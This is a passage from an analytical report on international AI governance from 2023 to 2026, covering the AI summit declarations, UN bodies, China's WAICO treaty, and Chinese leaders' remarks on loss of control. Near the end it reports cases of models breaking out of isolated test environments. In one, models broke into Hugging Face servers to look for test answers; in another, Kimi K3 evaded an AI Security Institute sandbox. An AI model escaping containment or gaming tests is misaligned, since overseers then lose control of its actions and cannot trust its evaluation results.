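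Sam Altman, the American head of OpenAI, revived the 2023 proposal for something like a regulator, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. He thought early forms of superintelligence might be only a couple of years away, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expected human-level general AI within about five years. The governments' declaration contains none of that urgency.

The declaration, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), comes closest to a warning in its paragraph on security. The governments noted that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". They recognised the importance of secure systems, voluntary measures led by industry, technical solutions and policies "that enable innovation". They did not name any danger or mention fears about AI anywhere in the declaration.

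The governments were far more explicit that the text did not bind them. "Voluntary" appears ten times in about two pages, and "non-binding" three times. The governments wrote only "we take note" of most of the summit's products, such as a charter on spreading access to AI. In diplomatic usage, that phrase implies neither approval nor disapproval. The one product that directly concerned safety was the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, tests and good practice that developers can use if they wish.

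The ministry lists 90 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency, as endorsers. The countries include China, the United States, Britain, Russia, Iran and Ukraine. Early reports gave slightly lower totals, such as the 86 countries and two organisations in Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). The Indian government had delayed publication by a day to collect more signatures, according to Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'*.

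American officials rejected global governance of AI at the summit but signed anyway. The signature suggests that Washington may accept voluntary cooperation, according to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026). Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, which is critical of the industry, told the news agency AFP that the American signature showed the agenda was "AI-industry approved" and did not meaningfully protect the public.

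The companies' promises also weakened. In New Delhi, AI developers committed to sharing anonymised information about how people use AI and to better testing in different languages, but they did not repeat the Seoul pledge to hold back models that were too dangerous. The Seoul pledge had limited effect too, since IAPS found that several signatories had still not published the safety frameworks they had promised.

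### How the summit texts changed

For Seoul, the table uses the ministers' statement, because China did not attend the leaders' session.

| | Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest phrase on risk | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | "severe risks" from a "propensity to evade human oversight" | No specific danger; AI should be "safe, secure and trustworthy" | "potential security aspects" |
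| Commitment to rules | None; a promise to cooperate | A plan to propose risk thresholds; not binding | None; more coordination of governance | None; "voluntary and non-binding" |
| China | Signed | Did not sign | Signed | Signed |
| United States | Signed | Signed | Did not sign | Signed |
| Britain | Signed | Signed | Did not sign | Signed |
| European Union | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |

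The governments became more specific about extreme risk between Bletchley and Seoul, then dropped the subject within nine months. The New Delhi text also left out the general statement that AI should be safe. None of the four texts mentions extinction, so existential risk was never explicitly part of what the governments agreed on.

China signed three of the four summit texts, and the one it did not sign has the most detailed account of loss of control. Chinese diplomats may have diluted the texts they signed, but four texts are weak evidence for this, and Bletchley does not fit the pattern because China endorsed the word "catastrophic" there. Britain and the United States refused to sign the Paris text, then signed one in New Delhi that was weaker on safety.

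### Why the language on risk weakened

The two main explanations for the summits' shift from the dangers of AI towards development are that China and developing countries pushed for it, or that the host governments and the US government did.

China wanted the summits to spend more time on development, and its delegates at Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi all asked for wider access to AI. The number of signatories more than tripled between the first summit and the fourth, mostly because countries that buy AI instead of building it had joined. Many of them had more reason to worry about being left behind than about a superintelligent system built abroad. A podcast from CGAIG, a research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, discusses the New Delhi summit as a "strategic pivot from security to development".

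Liang Zheng of Tsinghua University joined several rounds of consultations before the New Delhi summit and made detailed recommendations on the "final documents", according to Tsinghua I-AIIG, where he is vice dean. This is direct evidence of Chinese work on a summit text, and it is firmer than anything known about China's role at Bletchley. However, Liang belonged to the working group on resilience, innovation and efficiency, whose part of the declaration is about energy use and affordable systems. His institute does not say what he recommended or whether the drafters accepted any of it.

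The Seoul statement is the best argument against blaming developing countries. A development agenda competes with safety for time at a summit, but negotiators in Seoul covered both. The ministers promised to help developing countries build AI skills and to study systems that deceive people and copy themselves. India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda all signed the statement.

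The hosts' choices explain more. Yoon added "innovation and inclusivity" to the Seoul summit's subject in its opening session, in which China had no part. By May 2024, French officials had told CSIS that safety would be only one of five topics in Paris. That was almost nine months before the Paris summit and well before Donald Trump's election, so his administration cannot have been the original cause. President Emmanuel Macron was at the time describing AI as a "battle" for talent, infrastructure and investment, and a summit devoted to catastrophe would have been poorly suited to attracting investors.

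The delegates in Paris also had limited room to change the statement, because the European Union's member states had unanimously approved it by the evening of 6 February, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025). That was four days before the summit and seventeen days after Trump took office. The safety agenda had shrunk long before Washington could have asked for changes or the French could have softened phrases in the hope of a US signature, though both may have happened later.

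New Delhi was similar. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft dated 10 February, already contained the security paragraph in its final form nine days before Chen spoke. India had organised the summit around seven themes, from jobs to energy efficiency, and wanted it to demonstrate AI's practical benefits. It also announced more than $250 billion in infrastructure pledges. Indian officials had their own reasons, independent of China, to care about access to AI. Because India is a developing country as well as the host, the two explanations partly overlap here.

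Details of the New Delhi declaration suggest American influence. Negotiators renamed a proposed "AI Safety Commons" the "Trusted AI Commons", and the declaration omits the word "inclusivity", a central theme of Prime Minister Narendra Modi's speech. DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026), a consultancy's analysis, attributes such changes to "external pressure" without naming a country. China is unlikely to have objected to "inclusivity", which its diplomats had been demanding for years. The United States is more likely to have done so, since it had refused to sign a statement with "inclusive" in its title and its officials disliked global governance. The Paris signatories had called for more coordination of governance, while those in New Delhi mentioned only cooperation.

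Some of the changes suited Beijing. The New Delhi declaration omits human rights, which appeared in all three earlier texts. It includes the phrase "respecting national sovereignty" and welcomes open-source applications "where appropriate". But India also values sovereignty and open technology, and several other endorsers would have been glad to see human rights left out.

The hosts probably did most to remove extreme risk from the summits, and the United States probably helped remove what was left before New Delhi. There is no good evidence that China asked for weaker warnings, and no sign that it tried to keep the existing ones. Chinese diplomats could have proposed the sentence in China's own initiative about keeping AI under human control, which would have been stronger than anything in the Paris priorities or the New Delhi declaration. No account of the summits, Chinese or otherwise,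 mentions them doing so.

Switzerland will host the 2027 summit in Geneva. That may suit governments that want to put safety back on the agenda, because Switzerland has a reputation for building consensus and signed the Seoul statement. Beijing has given little indication of whom it will send or what it will ask for. After the New Delhi summit, IAPS wondered whether China was saving its ambitions for its own AI conference in Shanghai in summer 2026.

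## The United Nations and the World AI Cooperation Organization, 2024 to 2026

China could advance its own proposals more freely at the United Nations than at the summits, because it could table resolutions there and count on support from many developing countries. It also set out to found an intergovernmental body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai in July 2026. Beijing therefore had several chances to put binding rules on extreme risk into a draft it controlled, if it wanted them.

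### The General Assembly resolutions of 2024

On 21 March 2024 the General Assembly adopted its first general resolution on AI. The United States drafted it, and China was one of more than 120 co-sponsors. On 1 July the Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on capacity-building, which means helping developing countries obtain the skills, computing power and technology to use AI. More than 140 countries, including the United States, co-sponsored it.

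Both resolutions passed without a vote. China's leaders are proud of this consensus, and Xi Jinping mentioned it in his keynote speech in Shanghai two years later. BRICS Africa Channel's *2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference & High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance* (2026) prints the speech in full.

The American resolution promoted "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI and called on countries not to use systems that can't be operated in line with human rights law. The Chinese resolution dealt with training, infrastructure and access, and called for a fair and non-discriminatory business environment, a phrase that Chinese diplomats could use against American chip controls. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, described the two texts as complementary and said the American one was more general.

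Both resolutions left out military AI, and neither dealt with extinction or loss of control. They are only recommendations, like almost everything the General Assembly adopts. The Chinese text is still useful evidence of China's priorities, because a sponsor chooses the subject. China used its resolution for the whole UN to ask for capacity-building, though a year earlier it had asked other countries at the Security Council for warning systems and a stop button.

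### The scientific panel, the Global Dialogue and American opposition

In September 2024, UN members agreed in the Global Digital Compact to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular Global Dialogue on AI Governance. They settled the terms on 26 August 2025 in resolution 79/325 (UN General Assembly, *Круг ведения и условия создания и функционирования Независимой международной научной группы*, 2025, in Russian).

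The panel has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity. They assess existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, and publish a yearly summary that must be relevant to policy but not prescribe it. Governments then discuss the summary at the Dialogue, where they can also raise other issues. Neither body can make rules or check compliance, which makes them much weaker than the UN entity Guterres proposed in 2023.

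China supported both bodies, and the August resolution passed without a vote, so the United States didn't try to block it. The American position was much harder four weeks later, on 24 September, at a high-level Security Council debate on AI organised by South Korea, which held the presidency. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the Council that the United States totally rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control and global governance of AI. China's vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, backed a central role for the UN and opposed unilateralism and protectionism.

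The countries disagreed over whether the UN should have any role in governing AI, but they were closer on binding rules than these two statements suggest. Kratsios rejected a system of central control that the UN had not set up and China had not asked for. Ma supported a UN panel that writes summaries and a meeting that discusses them.

On 12 February 2026 the Assembly approved all 40 members of the panel by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. China voted in favour, as did America's allies in Europe and Asia. Guterres called the result "a foundational step toward global scientific understanding of AI", according to LexisNexis' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). The American delegate said the panel went beyond the UN's mandate.

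The Dialogue held its first session in July 2026. Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, has little hope for either body. He writes that the UN's initiatives "cannot lead to hard law AI regulation" and that nobody there is discussing a treaty to regulate AI (Magliveras 2026). He may be too dismissive of the panel, since negotiators would probably need to agree on some of the science before they could agree on limits. But in the meantime China gave up nothing by supporting these bodies, and American opposition made its support look bolder than it was.

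### From Li Qiang's proposal to the signing in Shanghai

Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference, an annual trade fair and diplomatic meeting in Shanghai. He warned that AI could become exclusive to a few countries and companies, and complained that AI governance was fragmented. Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* presented the plan as a counterweight to Western rule-making that would offer training, research partnerships and shared open-source models.

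The conference also issued an action plan on the same day. The plan, published in English by Xinhua as *Action Plan on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), describes AI as a potential "international public good" that brings "unprecedented risk challenges". Most of it concerns innovation, infrastructure, data, energy and help for developing countries. The passage on safety calls for risk assessments, management by tier and category, a testing system, and shared information about threats so that countries can respond to emergencies. The plan also supports the UN's panel and Dialogue.

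The plan's safety passage is more detailed than the 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative. Sharing information about threats is particularly useful because a dangerous capability that appears in one country's model may soon appear in another's. But the plan doesn't require anyone to share it, and it sets no level of danger at which a government must act.

Chinese officials denied suspicions that China wanted to replace the UN with a body of its own. They called the UN the "main channel" for AI governance and the new organisation a "useful supplement", according to Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025*. Zhou Haibing, the deputy head of China's economic planning agency, was still using the phrase "main channel" in June 2026, according to Zhao (2026), *China welcomes wider participation in global AI cooperation body*.

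Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed the agreement for China on 16 July 2026. Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan sent deputy prime ministers, and Guterres watched the ceremony, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). His presence made it harder to portray WAICO as a rival to the UN. Eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

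After signing, the agreement needed three ratifications to enter into force. The first came only on 6 November, when the Standing Committee of China's National People's Congress approved it in *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026). Three days later, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun counted 38 founding members but still described the organisation as under preparation (Cao and Sun, 2026, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*). WAICO still needed two more ratifications before it could legally begin work.

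Even so, the agreement is a treaty, and China proposed it, signed it and ratified it before anyone else. China is therefore willing to accept some binding obligations on AI.

### What the agreement allows WAICO to do

According to Magliveras's article-by-article review of the agreement, one of WAICO's four purposes is to address AI's risks together and promote "safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy AI". The other three are to develop AI for everyone's benefit, to expand cooperation in a non-discriminatory environment, and to give poorer countries better access to the technology. The agreement limits WAICO to civilian AI, so it can't deal with autonomous weapons.

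Under WAICO's list of functions, its staff would run a platform that matches supply and demand among members, organise training, encourage open-source projects, and promote global governance in line with the UN's work. They would also help members "align and coordinate" their AI strategies, governance rules and technical standards. This last task is the most relevant to safety. Members could, for example, agree on a common way to test whether a model helps people make biological weapons, and each government could then require the test at home.

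In Magliveras's account, WAICO has no power to inspect a laboratory or data centre, order a company to withdraw a model, or punish a member that ignores a standard. A member can also leave on a year's notice. Magliveras wonders whether WAICO might still one day produce "hard law", meaning legally binding principles, without a further treaty. That seems unlikely given the functions he lists, because an international organisation can bind its members only as far as they have agreed, and these governments agreed to align, coordinate and share.

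The voting rule is surprisingly strong for such a mild organisation. A Council of all the members takes decisions, and two thirds of them make a quorum. The Council must try for consensus first, but if that fails, a two-thirds majority of those present and voting is enough. With 38 members, a quorum would be 26, and if only those 26 attended and all voted, 18 votes, fewer than half of the membership, would carry a decision. The rule gives China no veto.

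China has usually insisted on consensus in AI governance. It may have accepted majority voting here because it expects to be on the winning side, or because losing a vote on training courses would do it little harm. A regulator would need a similar rule, because under consensus the country with the most dangerous systems could block every decision about them.

Magliveras is more worried about how few countries are needed for WAICO to start work. If only three ratified, two of them could form a quorum, and WAICO would be little more than a bilateral arrangement. He also points to its funding. Members pay according to a scale borrowed from the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for international mail, but WAICO can also earn revenue from joint projects and, if the Council approves, accept money from companies, individuals and other outsiders. The agreement forbids contributions that would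 distort WAICO's aims, but a body set up to police AI companies would probably need stricter limits on taking their money.

### Who joined and who stayed out

SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists 37 countries, with sixteen in Asia, thirteen in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe (Belarus, Serbia and Georgia). China's partners include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa. The list doesn't include the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, India or any member of the European Union. Thailand is also absent, although its prime minister spoke at the conference the day after the signing.

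WAICO's 37 member countries cover nearly half of the world's population and territory, according to a Chinese estimate that SESEC cites. That is broad enough to matter for trade and development, but the membership matters much less for frontier AI. China is the only member with companies close to the frontier, so WAICO couldn't restrain the American developers who lead the field. Any limit it set would apply mainly to China, which gives Beijing a good reason not to want one there.

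At the Security Council in 2023, Mozambique was open to a treaty on existential risk, while Russia opposed any supranational oversight of AI. Russia has signed on to WAICO, which is fairly good evidence that it doesn't expect the organization to become a supranational oversight body.

India's absence probably hurts China more than Europe's does. India is the largest developing country, hosted the previous AI summit, and belongs to BRICS, the group of emerging economies in which China is the strongest member. India had instead joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure AI supply chains. *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* (Ng and Chan, 2026) reports that Japan, Britain, Australia, Israel and the Philippines also joined. IAPP's *China promotes AI sovereignty and open models* counts 24 signatories.

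### Influence, markets or a voice for poorer countries

George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy in Washington, told Ng and Chan that WAICO could be seen as China's answer to Pax Silica. But Li Qiang proposed WAICO in July 2025, and the United States launched Pax Silica late that year, which suggests that the idea for WAICO did not originate as a response to it. American pressure may still have made China hurry, or made WAICO more attractive to countries that didn't want to depend on Washington.

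Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a research firm, makes a stronger case that China is acting out of self-interest in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*. She thinks China is using WAICO to compete with the United States over global governance and to get developing countries to build on Chinese AI. Free Chinese models are popular in those countries, partly because there are few cheap, open American alternatives. A country whose hospitals and ministries run on Chinese models will also tend to buy Chinese chips and cloud services and find it expensive to switch.

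The agreement supports Schaefer's reading in at least two places. A platform that matches supply and demand is close to a marketplace, and China would provide most of the supply of advanced AI. The work on standards could matter even more. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from a body of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities, lists harmonised technical standards first among WAICO's functions. Even non-binding standards can affect trade, because governments write them into contracts and manufacturers design products to meet them. SESEC questions whether members will have a real say or will end up adopting standards led by China.

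Chinese officials and scholars describe WAICO as a correction to an unfair system. CISS's *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), a forum at Tsinghua University, credits it with giving developing countries more representation and a stronger voice. Economic Daily's *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary in a state newspaper, says developing countries are badly under-represented and governance is too fragmented. The first complaint is fair, since the Group of Seven has no developing country members and the OECD has few. The second is odder, because the article also celebrates the creation of another body, which could add to the fragmentation.

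Some of WAICO's members seem to share the Chinese view, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The Chinese foreign ministry's *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026) reports that Guterres and the leaders of Kazakhstan, Cambodia and Thailand praised China's contribution and hoped WAICO would help to create a future "that leaves no country behind". The ministry attributes these views to the four men collectively and quotes none of them. RCC, six of whose members had signed the agreement, expected "balanced rules of the game" that would also serve countries still developing their own technology. The signatures are better evidence than the praise, though a government may sign because it wants training places and cheap models.

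Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on courses and seminars over five years, new cooperation centres with six regional groups, and a Chinese weather-warning system for 30 countries. Johanna Costigan of DigiChina thinks such offers matter to countries without frontier AI companies, which make up most of the world. But she doubts that China would put its promises of equality and diversity ahead of its political preferences, and gives the example of Taiwan, which is building its own language model to depend less on Chinese ones.

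The agreement fits both accounts in part. Each member can vote in the Council, and the chair is supposed to rotate among regions or at least reflect "equitable geographical distribution", so small countries would have a more formal say than they had over the Bletchley Declaration. But WAICO makes few rules, so members would mostly get equal access to a programme of cooperation. China would gain customers and goodwill from that programme, its partners would gain skills and technology, and these motives are compatible.

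Neither motive has much to do with existential risk. When Guo explained the ratification in November, he said WAICO would focus on practical cooperation and capacity-building for the Global South. He didn't mention safety or risk in the remarks that Cao and Sun report. Schaefer finds China's offer more attractive than most of its earlier attempts to found technology bodies, but she is waiting for a broader range of countries to join before she is convinced. Broader membership would show that WAICO appeals to more countries, but it would still have no inspectors.

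### What a binding regime for extreme risk would need

The Chemical Weapons Convention shows what is missing. It specifies which chemicals it covers and in what quantities, and it requires declarations and inspections. A member that breaks the rules can lose its rights under the treaty or be reported to the Security Council. A treaty on frontier AI would need equivalents. It would have to define which systems were dangerous enough to control, perhaps by the computing power used in training or by test results. Inspectors would need access to data centres and laboratories. Penalties for countries or companies that ignored the limits would have to outweigh the advantage of having a stronger model than their rivals.

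China's proposals cover part of the first requirement and none of the other two.

| What a regime needs | Closest Chinese proposal | WAICO | UN panel and Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Testing and management by level of risk; no levels specified | Can align members' rules and standards | The panel can assess risks but not set limits |
| Inspection | Testing and information-sharing; no international inspectors | No inspection power | No inspection power |
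| Sanctions | None; opposes "unilateral coercive measures" | No penalties for unsafe AI | None |

The idea of risk levels has hardly developed since the 2023 Initiative. The chair's statement from the 2026 Shanghai conference, also published by BRICS Africa Channel, only proposes to "explore" management by tier and category. China issued the statement as host, so it is a good guide to Beijing's wishes but not to what the other governments there had accepted.

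The statement comes closest to frontier risk in a paragraph on large language models. It says that leading AI companies should develop them "with prudence", give them the necessary guardrails and deploy them safely. The dangers it names are to finance, electricity, telecommunications and transport. Like Zhang's 2023 speech, it addresses its request to companies and does not require governments to enforce it. The statement also calls for global mechanisms for managing crises, but in a paragraph about terrorists and organised crime.

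The chair's statement raises the possibility of new international rules on only one specific subject, trade. It suggests that governments "consider formulating international economic and trade rules for AI", to keep supply chains stable and let companies from every country compete fairly. In 2023 Chinese diplomats asked for a legal instrument on weapons in space but only a "mechanism" on AI. Three years later they were ready to discuss rules for AI trade, but on safety they still preferred to explore a tiered approach and have companies add guardrails.

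In his speech, Xi urged countries to align their AI strategies, rules and technical standards and to agree soon on a "consensus-based" global framework. He didn't ask for binding limits. The framework could in principle contain them, but any country could block them because agreement would require consensus. Xi also warned of loss of control and proposed laws, monitoring, warning systems and emergency responses, but he didn't ask for an international body to supervise these measures.

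The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is a binding treaty that does nothing about extreme risk. It obliges the states that ratify it to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to consider banning uses that are incompatible with them. It has no inspectors, and it lets governments exempt activities that protect their national security. The United States and Britain signed it in September 2024. So the Western powers, too, have been readier to accept legal duties on familiar harms than on frontier AI.

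### The 2025 call for red lines

In September 2025, as leaders gathered for the General Assembly, more than 200 prominent people, including AI researchers and former heads of state, signed a Global Call for AI Red Lines. They wanted governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that no AI system may do, with proper enforcement. Chinese and Western scientists had drawn up a list of such prohibitions in Beijing in March 2024, but without a deadline for governments.

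Xi's Shanghai speech is among the most authoritative Chinese statements on AI governance since then. He didn't mention red lines or say there was any kind of system nobody should build. He wanted AI to be "always under human control", an aim that a red line might serve. A red line would also need a definition of losing control and a rule for what a government must do about a system that is close to it.

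Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, told DigiChina that China now has more reason to address the signatories' concerns. When Chinese models were far behind, officials treated the safety of the most capable models as a distant problem. Now that Chinese models are close to the frontier, Beijing wants foreign customers and governments to trust them, and showing that it takes the dangers seriously may help. Lu leaves open whether the change is sincere and whether action will follow.

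Endorsing the call would have carried little immediate risk for China. The United States had rejected global governance of AI outright, so a Chinese demand for binding red lines would probably have led to no agreement but earned China some credit with scientists and smaller countries. Xi did not endorse the call in Shanghai, where he had a new organisation to launch and the UN Secretary-General was in the audience. He announced 5,000 training places instead.

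## Loss of control in Chinese leaders' speeches and talks with the United States, 2025 to 2026

In Shanghai, Xi called for measures to "forestall loss of control", though he did not ask for red lines. Chinese diplomats had hinted at that danger since 2023 and regulators had described it since 2024, but now the country's leader had named it in a speech that state media published in full. Four months later, the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, went further and printed a warning that AI could threaten human survival.

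### Ding Xuexiang's gray rhino, January 2025

Ding Xuexiang, a vice-premier and one of the seven members of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's top body, spoke at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 21 January 2025. He then took a question about AI from the forum's founder, Klaus Schwab. The official summary of his answer is the Chinese Consulate General in Mumbai's *Ding Xuexiang on Enabling AI and Other Scientific and Technological Innovation* (2025).

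Ding compared AI to a car on an expressway, whose driver would not dare to accelerate without knowing that the brakes worked. He then warned of a "gray rhino", which China Daily explains as a danger that people can see but ignore. The official summary uses the term for what the world would face if countries were "left to descend into a disorderly competition", not for AI itself.

A race between countries is a different worry from loss of control, because two countries could race each other into a disaster with AI systems that did exactly what their owners wanted. Ding also said that AI might turn out to be a "Pandora's box". China Daily connects this phrase with uncontrollable risks, but neither account reports him describing a system that escapes its makers. He promised that China would not "engage in excessive international competition". China was behind in the race in January 2025, which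 gave it an obvious interest in criticising it.

Ding's request was stronger than his warning. He wanted the United Nations to play a central role and countries to draw up "strong and effective rules" together. Chinese diplomats had usually asked for norms, principles or a framework, and rules sound more like obligations. He said that the UN's work on nuclear safety and biosecurity offered useful experience. The International Atomic Energy Agency has inspectors, but the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans a whole class of weapons, has none to check that members obey. Ding didn't say which model he preferred, and no proposal in China's action plan of July 2025 made the choice clear.

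### Xi's speech of 17 July 2026

Xi had raised loss of control once before, at a Politburo study session in January 2026, but that discussion was about future technologies in general. The same month, *People's Daily* printed a conversation about superintelligence between one of its commentators and Yi Zeng, the scientist who had warned the Security Council of extinction. The subject was becoming respectable in Party media, but it had not yet appeared in a major public speech by Xi.

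The full English text, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), is organised around four "observations". The first is about openness and innovation, and the second is about risk. Xi said that AI should be "a trusted tool for humanity". He asked countries to take seriously "the various types of inherent and secondary risks that AI may trigger" and to put in place laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response so that AI is "always under human control".

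The Chinese for "inherent and secondary" is *neisheng he yansheng* (内生和衍生), roughly "arising from within and derived". Xi defined neither term. An inherent risk would come from the AI system itself, such as a flaw in its design or behaviour that its developers did not expect. A secondary risk would come from how people use the system or from its effects on society, such as fraud or unemployment. Inherent risks could include a machine that pursues its own aims, but they also include security bugs.

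In the next sentence, Xi asked countries to "jointly oppose overstretching the national security concept" in AI and putting one country's security above others'. He clearly meant the American restrictions on advanced chips, which are the only thing he asked countries to oppose in the paragraph. He did not name any type of AI system that countries should refuse to build.

The phrase "loss of control" comes near the end of the speech. Xi said AI was advancing "at a staggering speed" and concluded that countries must make oversight "precise and effective" and "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". He did not say who might lose control of what, so his sentence would cover a company's AI agent that deletes the wrong files as well as a superintelligence.

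Xi also compared AI to a horse, as Zhang Jun had in the Security Council three years earlier. Zhang had described a runaway horse and wanted people to have a stop button. Xi called AI a "fine steed" and said China's laws and ethical principles are meant to ensure that it "gallops with both speed and stability". His speech included the warning systems and emergency responses that Zhang had asked for, but not the stop button. Like Ding, who had compared AI to a car, Xi wanted AI to be both safer and faster.

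### Whether Xi meant what Western researchers mean

Writing for DigiChina, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a research institute in Berlin, compared the speech with Xi's earlier statements. She pointed out that controllability is an old theme of Chinese policy and has several meanings. She found the reference to loss of control more interesting because it was Xi's first known use of the phrase about AI specifically.

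Even so, Arcesati doubted that Chinese leaders were worried about alignment in the sense Western safety researchers use, who fear that a very capable system could have goals its makers never intended. She saw the words "inherent and secondary" as one possible sign of this worry. As evidence against it, she cited an essay published in the Party's top theory journal the day before the speech. If the essay is a fair guide, the Party may understand human control more broadly, as the preservation of human judgement and power in a world full of AI. People could lose that kind of control gradually, by handing over decisions, without any system disobeying them.

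Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group was more struck by the prominence Xi gave to safety. Chinese leaders had usually mentioned it at the end of their remarks on AI or in a brief catch-all reference. In Shanghai Xi gave it its own section, and he had also discussed it at some length at a national science conference a few days earlier. Lu called this a "subtle but meaningful posture shift" and linked it to Chinese models approaching the frontier. She added that China still concentrated on the safety of applications and placed only modest requirements on the underlying models.

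The two readings are compatible, since a government can take a danger more seriously without understanding it as foreign researchers do. Arcesati's doubt is harder to settle because the speech gives too little detail, though other Chinese texts help a little. According to AsiaOne's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), the internet regulator's safety framework of September 2024 had already described future AI that might obtain resources on its own, copy itself and compete with humans for control. Whoever drafted Xi's speech could therefore have drawn on earlier official language about losing control of AI.

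A week after the speech, a commentary on *Qiushi*'s website used *shikong* in much the Western sense. It discussed an incident that the American company OpenAI had just disclosed. Two of its models, one of them unreleased, broke out of an isolated environment while taking a test of their ability to exploit security flaws. They gained access to the internet and broke into the servers of the platform Hugging Face to look for material about the test. The commentator compared them to an examinee who bursts out of the exam room to search the teacher's drawers for the answers.

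He then explained the alignment problem accurately to his Party audience, using Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that is told to make as many paperclips as possible and turns the whole planet into paperclips. He concluded that a system can be dangerous without malice, because it removes whatever obstructs its task. He also cited Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that people lose control of AI completely, and gave the sceptical view of Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist.

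The commentator blamed the incident on the American preference for leaving AI to the market, complained that European regulation was bad for innovation, and wrote that refusing to develop AI was "by no means" the answer. The argument against American policy became harder to make in August, when, according to AsiaOne, the Chinese model Kimi K3 got round the restrictions of a test environment run by Britain's AI Security Institute.

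A signed web commentary has little authority and doesn't prove what Xi had in mind. But it suggests that Party writers on AI probably knew what Western researchers fear.

### September 2026: "fearmongering" and the security minister's essay

In September, several people at leading American companies warned publicly that AI might kill everyone. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, announced in an essay that his company would slow its AI development as a precaution. He also argued that Chinese companies might pull ahead, which would create a "significant national security risk", as ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports.

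Guo Jiakun, the foreign ministry spokesman, replied on 14 September that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper sound global governance and served nobody's interest. Lim (2026), in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, treats the rebuke as a response to Amodei's essay, which had also described the AI race as one between democratic and authoritarian states.

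Commentators, including Catherine Thorbecke in The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), have taken the word "fearmongering" as a dismissal of the idea that AI could destroy humanity. But the ministry had published Guo's statement in answer to a narrower claim, that a "Chinese AI advantage" would endanger American security. Free Press Journal's *China Calls For Global AI Governance Framework* (2026) reproduces the post and Guo's remarks a day later, when reporters asked him about the American warnings themselves. He said it was all the more important to "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control", and that no single country or company could find effective solutions alone.

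The two answers suggest that Beijing objected more to being portrayed as the villain than to the warnings about AI. Guo was willing to discuss AI getting out of control as a shared problem under the UN, but he would not accept it as a reason for America to stay ahead. He did not repeat the warnings of extinction, however, and a spokesman's answers to reporters carry little authority.

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on 13 September in the journal of China's internet regulator. His ministry runs China's foreign intelligence and secret police. In Cowhig's translation, *PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026), Chen begins by calling AI the main arena of global technological competition. He describes innovation as the main driving force of Chinese AI policy and security as its baseline.

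Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, counts six major risks in the essay. Chen first warned that AI was "directly threatening our political security, institutional security, and ideological security", because hostile forces could use it to cheaply invent political rumours and stir up anger. He also wrote about espionage, data leaks, military operations, the use of algorithms to govern society, and American controls on technology. He named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking, but did not accuse anyone of using them against China.

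Chen does not mention human extinction in the essay, as Thorbecke noted. He was most afraid of losing the Party's control over what people in China read and believe. The essay is good evidence for Arcesati's point that "control" has several meanings in Chinese policy. It is weaker evidence that the leadership as a whole ignores the extreme risks, because a security minister's job is to look for enemies, and an American intelligence chief might well have produced a similar list.

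Chen wanted China to quickly build a comprehensive domestic system for preventing and controlling AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). He also called AI an "international public good" and criticised export controls and closed models, so he objected to limits on access to American AI as well as to its dangers.

### The Washington summit

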